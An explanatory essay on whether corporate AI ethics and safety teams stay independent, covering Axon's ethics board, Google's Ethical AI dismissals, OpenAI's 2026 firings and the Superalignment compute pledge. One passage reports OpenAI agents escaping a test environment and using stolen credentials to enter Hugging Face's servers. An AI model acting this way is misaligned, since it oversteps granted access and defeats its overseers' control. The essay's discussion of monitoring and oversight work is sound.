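The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the council advises on "a limited number of products per year" and an Axon executive vice president leads it. The company calls it independent. A year after Axon created the council, the company's website had neither public reports from it nor its operating principles, so outsiders could not tell when Axon had to consult it. Axon had also removed the old board's reports from the site, although the Policing Project kept copies on its own site.

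The pause on the drone was short. In January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference in Las Vegas, though the company said Taser drones in schools were still only an idea. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some of these machines can emit a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle to distract people.

A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones altogether. It complained that the new council had replaced both the ethics board and the Community Advisory Coalition, and that Smith still had not committed to following the council's advice. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analyzed, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The estimate also does not account for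 the misuse that had worried a majority of the ethics board.

Axon had no Taser drone for sale in September 2023, so the resignations may have contributed to a long delay. But in November 2026 the company agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.*). The agreement covers a drone system that helps police respond to calls and is no evidence that Axon has revived the armed version, but it gives Axon a much larger drone business than it had when the board voted.

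### Face recognition returns

Axon's promise on face recognition lasted about three and a half years after the board resignations. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognize faces. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would take part, and no other police service had tested these cameras before. UNB, a news agency, reported that the cameras could identify about 7,000 people on a "high-risk" watch list.

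The Daily Herald reported that Smith told the Associated Press the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He had made nearly the same distinction about the drone in 2022. His 2019 promise not to sell face matching "at this time" may allow a trial. But the Policing Project's *Policing Tech / Axon AI Ethics Board* describes a broader commitment by Axon not to proceed with developing such products, given the state of the technology. Testing them on the public is hard to reconcile with that commitment, unless the technology had improved enough to meet the board's conditions.

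Friedman did not think Axon had shown this. He objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The demand for a democratic process also met resistance in Edmonton, where police argued that they did not legally need approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner for a trial. The commissioner, Diane McLeod, said they did, according to the CBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had observed in Canada.

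The technical limits that made the promise easy to make in 2019 are also easing. In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a longer battery life. The company did not list face recognition among its features, but said the hardware could run AI tools the company had yet to develop. In 2019 the ethics board had expected to decide for itself when to reopen the question of face recognition. By the time Axon reopened it in Edmonton, the board no longer existed, and its former chair made his objections through the press.

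## Whether members can be dismissed: Google's Ethical AI team and later firings

The nine people who resigned from Axon's ethics board kept their livelihoods because they were outside, part-time advisers. Researchers on a company's own ethics or safety team depend on it for a salary, and often for shares they earn only by staying several years. Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team between December 2020 and February 2021. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. Each company blamed the researchers' conduct, while the researchers or their supporters suspected that the real reason was the researchers' criticism.

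### Why an employed critic is exposed

Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss someone at any time without explanation, unless the reason is illegal, such as race or, in some cases, reporting a danger to the authorities. Ethics researchers at companies publish papers and attend conferences much as professors do, but they don't have tenure, under which a university can normally dismiss a professor only for serious cause and after a hearing.

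Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, which usually still bind them after they leave. They are especially awkward for safety staff, because it is hard to explain what is dangerous about an unreleased model without describing it. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had removed non-disparagement clauses for departing employees and provisions that let it cancel equity they had already earned, according to CapEdge.

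Companies also require employees to get approval before publishing research. They do this for ordinary reasons, such as protecting patents and trade secrets, but they can also use it to hold back embarrassing results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish.

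A company that dislikes a finding can reject the paper, forbid the author to discuss its contents, and dismiss an author who objects too strongly. At Google, a dispute over a paper ended with its author leaving within about two weeks.

### The paper on large language models

The Ethical AI team in Google's research division studied how AI systems harm people and how engineers could measure and reduce the harm. Margaret Mitchell founded the team and led it with Timnit Gebru. Both helped develop model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups of people. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study in which facial analysis software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. VentureBeat noted that Google had featured her in promotional material as recently as May 2020.

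That autumn Gebru, four Google colleagues and academics outside the company wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper that asked whether language models could be too big. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a draft from one of the outside authors, the linguist Emily Bender. The paper described four kinds of risk:

- Training large models takes a great deal of energy and money.
- The models learn from more internet text than anyone can check, including abusive text.
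- The race for size draws researchers away from other approaches to language.
- Fluent output can persuade readers that a model understands what it writes.

Google had a direct interest in the subject, since it already used a large language model in its search engine.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes emails in which Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, each described the dispute to colleagues. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. About two months later, her manager's manager called her to a meeting with a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by November 27. The criticism was in a confidential document that a manager could read aloud to her, and Google would not tell her who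 had written it.

Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. He said it was approved and they sent it to the conference before the reviewers responded. According to Dean, the reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

Many of these claims are compatible, since the policy staff could have known about the project for two months and still have received the finished text a day before the deadline. Information Age reported that other Google employees also wrote that the internal process had initially approved the paper, and Dean does not deny this in his email.

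It is harder to tell whether Google treated this paper as it treated others. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's colleagues said that close to half of all papers reached the reviewers with a day or less to spare. Any academic referee might have made Dean's criticisms, but would normally have sent them to the authors and asked for a revision, which would have been a small change compared with withdrawing the paper.

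### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru replied to the order with conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone consulted in the review and give her their exact comments. She said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused. She also wrote to the internal mailing list Brain Women and Allies, urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because "it doesn't make a difference" and to think about pressure from outside the company.

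On December 2, 2020, Google told Gebru that it could not meet her demands and was accepting her resignation immediately. It also cut off her access to company systems, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Google said it was acting so quickly because her mailing-list email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru wrote on Twitter that Dean had fired her. She said she had asked for "simple conditions" and promised to respond after her vacation. Dean told staff that Gebru had offered to resign and the company had agreed, as Fortune (2020) reported.

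Dean's account has some basis, because Gebru had set conditions for staying. But she had proposed to discuss a leaving date, and Google chose the date itself and cited a complaint about her conduct, as an employer does when it fires someone. Google could have declined her conditions and waited for her answer, though she might then have resigned.

The protest was larger than the one that ended Google's advisory council the year before. An open letter called the episode "unprecedented research censorship" and had more than 1,200 signatures from Google employees when NDTV (2020) reported on it. By December 4, more than 1,400 employees and 1,900 others had signed. The total had passed 4,500 by December 8, according to a BBC report quoted in Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020).

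Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized that the departure had led some employees to question their place at the company, and promised a review. The Next Web (2020) collected scornful reactions from people who noticed that he still wrote as if she had simply left. Google did not reinstate her. Employees had made the company abandon a council that had never met, but bringing back a manager would have meant admitting that senior executives had wrongly dismissed her.

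Bender worked for a university, so Google could not order her to withdraw the paper, and she and her coauthors presented it at a conference in March 2021. It included a note that seven people had done the work and that some had removed their names because their employer required it. Having outside coauthors protected the finding but not Gebru's job.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the new structure

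Mitchell publicly defended Gebru. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of her account and said its security systems had detected thousands of files being sent from it to outside addresses. She had reportedly been using scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google investigated for about five weeks and fired her on February 19. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

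This is a more serious charge than the one against Gebru. A company has to protect its employees' private data even from a manager with good motives, and an automatic alarm is less open to suspicion than a manager's judgment about the tone of an email. But the dismissal also removed the most senior person still on the team who had openly criticized how Google treated Gebru. An employee who believes the company has discriminated against a colleague may find the evidence only in company records, and copying them may break a rule. Google never published the list of files, so outsiders can't tell whether Mitchell took only what concerned Gebru or much more.

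The day before the dismissal, Google announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would lead a new center for responsible AI within the research division. The center combined the Ethical AI team with other groups working on fairness and safety, and Croak reported to Dean. Members of the Ethical AI team complained that they had learned of the reorganization from the press, and one of them, Alex Hanna, wrote that they had been asked to trust decision-makers who then left them out of the decision.

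Dean also announced the results of the review Pichai had promised. He said the company should have handled Gebru's departure with more sensitivity, and apologized. Google would introduce new procedures for sensitive departures, work harder to keep employees, and tie part of senior executives' performance reviews to diversity goals. None of these measures gave ethics researchers new protection from dismissal.

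Several people resigned over the following year. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had supervised Gebru and publicly supported her, left in April 2021. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Gebru founded an independent research institute in December 2021, and Hanna and another colleague from Google joined it a few weeks later.

The center nevertheless grew. In May 2021, Croak said Google planned to double its responsible AI staff to about 200 people. Counting bodies or posts would make the episode look like an expansion, even though the Ethical AI team had lost both of its leaders.

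### Changes to research review

Google also changed the procedure that had started the dispute. In 2020 it had added an extra review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or categories of race and gender. Reuters found that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray Google's technology negatively, and one reviewer asked for "a positive tone".

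In February 2021, research managers promised a clearer review procedure by the middle of the year. They were testing a questionnaire that would estimate a project's risk in advance and show authors which reviews it needed. Early notice would have helped Gebru, whose main complaint about procedure was that the order came late and without reasons. The change made refusals more predictable, but the company still chose the reviewers and could refuse to publish, and authors could not appeal to anyone outside the management that had issued the refusal.

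A company can use this kind of review to control critics without firing anyone. A researcher with a secure job would still need permission to publish, and might get it by dropping a paragraph that reviewers could object to. Job security is therefore only part of what an independent researcher needs, though it does let them argue for keeping the paragraph.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

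The OpenAI case began with a break-in that the company disclosed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research group, examine internal records together. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

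METR published its report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager for safety. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI at first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

On October 8 the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said held oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each person's conduct:

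- Korbak had dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation, and had tried to follow the rules as they then stood.
- Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI systems *monitorable*, meaning that people can still detect bad behavior, partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
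- Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside assessors access, to preserve monitorability, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups.

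Korbak's contacts with METR made it hard to separate his work from the alleged offense. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Someone who handles an outside investigation has to pass information out of the company and must sometimes decide quickly whether an answer is allowed. If the rules are incomplete, the company can later call almost any forthcoming answer a violation.

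OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust. The company added that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

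According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the suspected leak involved model designs. The researchers said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

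Disappearing messages are consistent with either story, since people who handle secrets often use them to limit the damage if someone steals a phone, but leakers also use them to destroy evidence. An innocent employee who used them can no longer show what the messages said. Redwood had taken part in the investigation, so contact with one of its researchers was not suspicious in itself, but OpenAI could reasonably object to its employees discussing company business in a channel that kept no record.

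### The case for enforcing the rules

No company could accept a rule that safety researchers can never be fired, because they see unreleased models, security weaknesses and colleagues' personal information, and some will be careless or dishonest. OpenAI also had recent reason to worry. Free Press Journal noted that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

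Secrecy can also improve safety. If researchers describe a powerful training technique to friends elsewhere, a less careful developer may copy it. Executives who expect leaks will tell the safety team less, and the team will do its job less well. OpenAI's argument that its work requires "a high degree of trust" therefore has some merit.

The fired researchers asked for rules they could know beforehand, not for immunity. In its published answer, OpenAI accepted their recommendations but gave no details of the violations. Privacy may justify part of that silence, since employers rarely discuss dismissals in public, but it is a weaker reason when the employees themselves ask for the details and say they never received them in writing.

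A company can enforce confidentiality without letting executives decide whether to dismiss a researcher who has criticized them. Professional standards for internal auditors already call for the board to approve the chief auditor's removal. European Union law forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for performing that role's tasks, but allows dismissal for misconduct. A board committee or an outside arbitrator could similarly examine the evidence before a safety team member's dismissal takes effect. The company could suspend the person's access immediately, so a delay of a few weeks would not put secrets at risk.

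OpenAI already had a board committee responsible for safety, and the researchers wrote to it. In its published replies, OpenAI does not say whether the committee had examined the evidence before the researchers lost their jobs.

### Evidence of a breach or a pretext

A *pretext* is a stated reason that hides the real one, though the stated reason can also be true. An employee may have broken a minor rule, but the dismissal is still a pretext if managers would have overlooked the breach in someone less troublesome. Proof that Mitchell copied files or that Wang opened an email would therefore not establish that this was the real reason for the firing.

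| Person | Ground the company gave | The other account | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | A resignation, brought forward because of an email unfit for a manager | She set conditions and had not resigned | How Google treated other late papers and other angry emails by managers |
| Mitchell | Taking confidential documents and private data | She was looking for evidence of discrimination | The list of files and who received them |
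| Korbak | Mishandling sensitive information | Talking to METR was his job | His messages, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Mishandling sensitive information | He removed sensitive details and kept managers informed | The documents he shared, and his managers' recollections |
| Wang | Mishandling sensitive information; by her account, access to an executive's email | The IT department failed to remove the access | The request to IT and the log of messages she opened |

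Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because OpenAI presumably has the relevant records. If her request to IT exists and the log shows that she opened one sensitive message and promptly reported it, dismissal looks far out of proportion. If the log shows that she was reading messages for months, her account is not credible.

The best evidence of motive is probably how a company treats other employees for similar lapses. The charge of pretext is weaker if OpenAI has also fired people outside the safety teams, and much stronger if product managers who did the same received only a warning. A court can sometimes order a company to hand over disciplinary records, but the public rarely sees them.

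Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs soon after an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI, but the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it appears. The investigation gave them unusual amounts of sensitive information and many reasons to talk to outsiders, so an honest mistake or a real leak was more likely in those months than at other times.

Earlier firings at OpenAI add to the suspicion but don't settle it. Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had also warned the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that it had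 fired him because of his warnings.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed releasing erotic content on ChatGPT. According to the summary of that report in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false". Several disputed dismissals of safety staff in under three years are a reason for an outside inquiry, but they can't prove a pattern, because nobody has published how many people OpenAI fires for similar reasons in other departments.

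On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They set a deadline of November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Whether a team stays independent

Critics of the Google dismissals argued that a team whose leaders have lost their jobs over criticism is no longer independent, whatever its size. The argument depends on how likely the remaining members now think they are to be dismissed for speaking up. A researcher deciding whether to report a problem weighs the good it might do against the chance of dismissal multiplied by the cost of losing the job. If a researcher would lose $2 million in pay and unvested shares and puts the chance of dismissal at 1%, the expected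 cost of reporting is $20,000. If a colleague's firing raises that estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000, and some warnings that seemed worthwhile before no longer will.

How far the estimate rises depends on what colleagues know about the firing. If the company shows that someone sold a secret, people who sell no secrets have little to fear. If it gives only a general reason, they have to guess which of the person's actions led to the firing, and the safest course is to avoid them all. As Korbak and colleagues wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This uncertainty would be harmful even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

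Google's case suggests that the danger applied to research that questioned a technology central to the company's business, as the language-model paper did. This is a narrower conclusion than the critics drew. Work on fairness continued under Croak, with more people, and a researcher who wanted to measure errors in a translation system had little reason to feel less safe than before. A team can work for years without questioning a technology central to the business.

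The team was probably not independent before December 2020 either, because Google could always have dismissed its leaders. The team had a reputation for independence because Google had not yet done so, and the dismissals ended that reputation.

### What is known about colleagues who stayed

No published study has measured whether employees at Google or OpenAI became less willing to speak. Gebru believed that Google meant her dismissal as a message to other employees. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, reported that it had revived concerns about attempts to suppress debate. Wang warned OpenAI's remaining staff, in a post that NPR quoted, that anyone who spoke up about risks or cooperated with outside safety organizations "could be next". Gebru and Wang knew the companies closely, but both had lost their jobs and had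 reason to see the effect as large.

However, many employees have spoken out. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a public protest within two days of Gebru's departure. At OpenAI, 394 employees had signed the July 2026 appeal for tools to slow AI development, by the researchers' count, although that was before the firings. Signing with hundreds of others is much safer than writing a critical paper under one's own name, so many employees may sign petitions even when researchers avoid criticism in their papers.

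Speaking up may also achieve little, even where staff feel free to do it. According to the House members' letter, which cited The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time.

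To measure the effect of a dismissal, a company could survey employees anonymously before and after it, or count the safety concerns they file each month. For research teams, the number of critical papers abandoned before submission would reveal more than the number reviewers reject, since a frightened author never submits. Google and OpenAI could collect such figures, but only people inside would know whether a drop in reported concerns meant there were fewer problems or that employees were less willing to mention them.

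## Promised resources: OpenAI's Superalignment team

A safety researcher with a secure job and permission to publish still needs computers to run experiments. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. People familiar with its work told reporters that month that the team had never received most of the promised computing power.

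### The team's task

Chatbot developers rely heavily on human judgment. In a common training method, a model writes several answers to a question, a person ranks them, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method works only if people can recognize a good answer. If a much more capable system wrote a program too long and complicated for anyone to check, people might approve it without noticing that it was harmful.

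In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that the company had no solution for controlling superintelligent AI and that such systems might arrive within the decade. They set a goal of solving the problem in four years with a new team. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. Leike headed the existing alignment team, and most of its members joined the new one.

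Their plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it on a huge number of chips so that it could do much of the remaining work. They described three steps:

1. Train the system. Other AI models would help people judge work too difficult to check unaided, and the team would study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can check.
2. Examine the result, using automated searches for bad behavior and for warning signs in the model's internal workings.
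3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

Each step involves training or running large models, so the team could do little of this with ideas alone.

The team's job was research, not approving products, and other staff handled the safety of ChatGPT. But a well-equipped team might have reached a conclusion that OpenAI did not want to hear, such as that nobody knew how to control the company's next model. Sutskever and Leike wrote that a solution would need evidence strong enough to convince other researchers, and that if the team fell short, its findings should help others plan.

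### The wording of the pledge

Sutskever and Leike worded the pledge in two ways in the same announcement. At the top, they wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, they repeated the phrase about the 20% with "over the next four years" added at the end, and said this compute was for the general problem of aligning superintelligent AI. *Compute* means computing power, mostly time on the specialized chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

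In the longer version, "over the next four years" could describe when OpenAI would use the compute or when it would acquire it. The South China Morning Post wrote at the time that the pledge covered the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be far more. "Secured" is also vague, since a company might count chips it has ordered but not yet received.

OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted other researchers' compute toward the pledge.

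Leike welcomed the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The announcement ended by inviting machine learning researchers to apply for jobs. Some may have taken a job, or turned one down elsewhere, partly because of the pledge.

### What the team received

OpenAI divides its computing power among teams in a budget it revises every quarter. Between budgets, researchers can ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute, for new projects. Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the Superalignment team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team's regular allocation never came close to the promised 20% and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and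 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

One of these people said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years with most of the compute in the fourth. All of them agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

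Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more precise figure in the New Yorker in April 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to *OpenAI #16*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the article at length. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

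The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's six, so they can't be counted as ten independent sources. The people who described the shortage to Kahn were anonymous, but they had good reason to be, since they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. Former members of a team also have an interest in blaming its troubles on someone else. Leike, however, complained publicly under his own name. OpenAI has not published its allocation records, which could settle the matter.

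OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. In the passage thezvi quotes, the denial follows that claim rather than the figure of 1% to 2%, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also disputes the figure. Altman gave the magazine a more general explanation. Tech Brew quotes him as saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

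Executives can limit a team's research much more quietly by restricting its budget than by firing someone, because they don't have to accuse anyone and outsiders rarely hear about it. The effect on the Superalignment team resembled hollowing out, except that the team never received most of the resources it was promised.

The refusals may not have been hostile, however. Other OpenAI researchers were also asking for chips, and the company's products brought in money to buy more. Kahn does not report how often executives rejected other teams' flex requests. If they rejected most of those too, the Superalignment team suffered from a general shortage, but if they rejected few of them, OpenAI's priorities were the likelier cause.

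Some prominent researchers thought the danger from future AI was exaggerated and deserved less attention, because they believed AI as capable as people was still decades away. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among them. Progress since then has made that timetable much harder to defend. Goldman also points out that some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots came from researchers who were worried about future systems, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support them.

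### Testimony in 2026

In spring 2026, a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, she agreed on cross-examination that commercial AI needed a lot of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

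The Superalignment team's plan does not fit that answer well, because it called for "vast amounts of compute". OpenAI could fairly argue that it needed investors and paying customers to get chips on that scale, but this only justifies raising the money. The team's complaint was about how OpenAI divided the chips it already had.

Joshua Achiam, who testified in support of OpenAI, said the company was deeply committed to safety, according to the Piedmont Exedra. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case concerned OpenAI's mission as a charity, so the verdict does not show whether the company kept its pledge on compute.

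### How much a fifth can mean

A hypothetical company makes a similar pledge when it has 100 units of computing power, where a unit is a fixed number of chips running for a year. In the next four years, it has 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows what its safety team would receive under four interpretations of "20%".

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Team's share of the company's compute |
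|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original 100 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Falls from 5% to about 0.6% |
| A fifth of the original 100 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1% at first, about 2% at the end |
| A fifth of the original chips, for all four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | Falls from 20% to 2.5% |
| A fifth of each year's total | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | Stays at 20% |

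Under the most generous interpretation, the team gets fifteen times as much compute as under the least generous. Much of the difference comes from growth, because a fixed amount becomes a tiny share of the total when a company doubles its computing power every year. The rest depends on whether "compute" means chips or time on chips. Using 20 chips for four years provides 80 chip-years of work, four times as much as 20 chip-years spread over the same period.

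The reported share of 1% to 2% is far below what most readers of the announcement would have expected, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms. If the invented company spread its 20 units evenly, it would owe the team 5 units in the first year. Those 5 units would be 2% of its compute only if its total had reached 250 units, and 1% only if it had reached 500. For the reported share to be enough, OpenAI's compute would likewise have had to grow to between two and a half and five times its original level in less than a year.

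The four years run until July 2027, though, so a share of 1% in 2024 would not have broken the pledge if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the last year. OpenAI now has much more computing power than it had in 2023, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a modest expense, and research by other teams may already have used that much. The old hardware also fits the wording, since anything the company had secured by July 2023 would look old after a few years, but it would still have been a poor way to equip a team studying the most advanced models.

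### A pledge that outsiders could check

For anyone outside the company to check such a pledge, it has to include at least five terms:

- **Base.** The company says what the percentage is a percentage of, such as all the chip time it used in the previous quarter, and how it compares old chips with new ones.
- **Period.** It gives the dates on which the pledge starts and ends, and says what happens to the remaining compute if it closes the team early.
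- **Schedule.** It sets a minimum for each quarter, so that it can't put off the whole expense until the last year.
- **Priority.** It says whether the team's experiments keep their chips when a product needs more, and whether the team can use the newest hardware.
- **Auditor.** Somebody outside the company's management examines the records and publishes the team's share.

OpenAI gave a percentage and the length of the period, but described only vaguely what the percentage was of. It set no schedule or order of priority and named no auditor. It should also have said whether the chips were for this team or for anyone working on the problem.

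The schedule matters because a company gets much of the benefit of such a pledge immediately and pays for the compute later. Researchers join, others decide not to leave, and the press reports that the company takes the danger seriously. Leike told the New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool". The magazine thought the compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Once the researchers have arrived, the company has less to gain from keeping its promise, although it may still lose people and credibility if it breaks it.

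If a company considers its total computing power a trade secret, the auditor could publish only the percentage, which would tell competitors much less. A fixed share could also waste chips, since 25 researchers might not be able to use a fifth of a large company's computing power straight away, so the company could start with a smaller share and let other teams borrow whatever the researchers don't need. OpenAI's team asked for more chips than it got, so there is no sign that it had chips to spare.

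Three years after the pledge, OpenAI gave another figure of about 20%, this time for the extra compute used by new safety monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the figure in August, along with a pause in some training of the company's most advanced models. This suggests that OpenAI will devote a large amount of compute to some kinds of safety work. But monitoring is different from research on how to control future systems, and a 20% overhead on the monitored systems may be much less than 20% of the company's compute.

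### The end of the team in May 2024

The team's position had worsened six months earlier, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news, but said he regretted his part in it after most of the staff rebelled. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Sutskever left the board. According to some reports, Sutskever went on leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after November, which left Leike running the team without him.

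Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving. In his farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial" and did not mention computing power.

Leike was much more critical. On May 17 he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes "struggling for compute". But he urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture.

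Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs.

In a public reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn writes that their approach put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work about controlling later ones. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", which is close to the argument for having safety staff work alongside other researchers. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply that answers the complaint about computing power.

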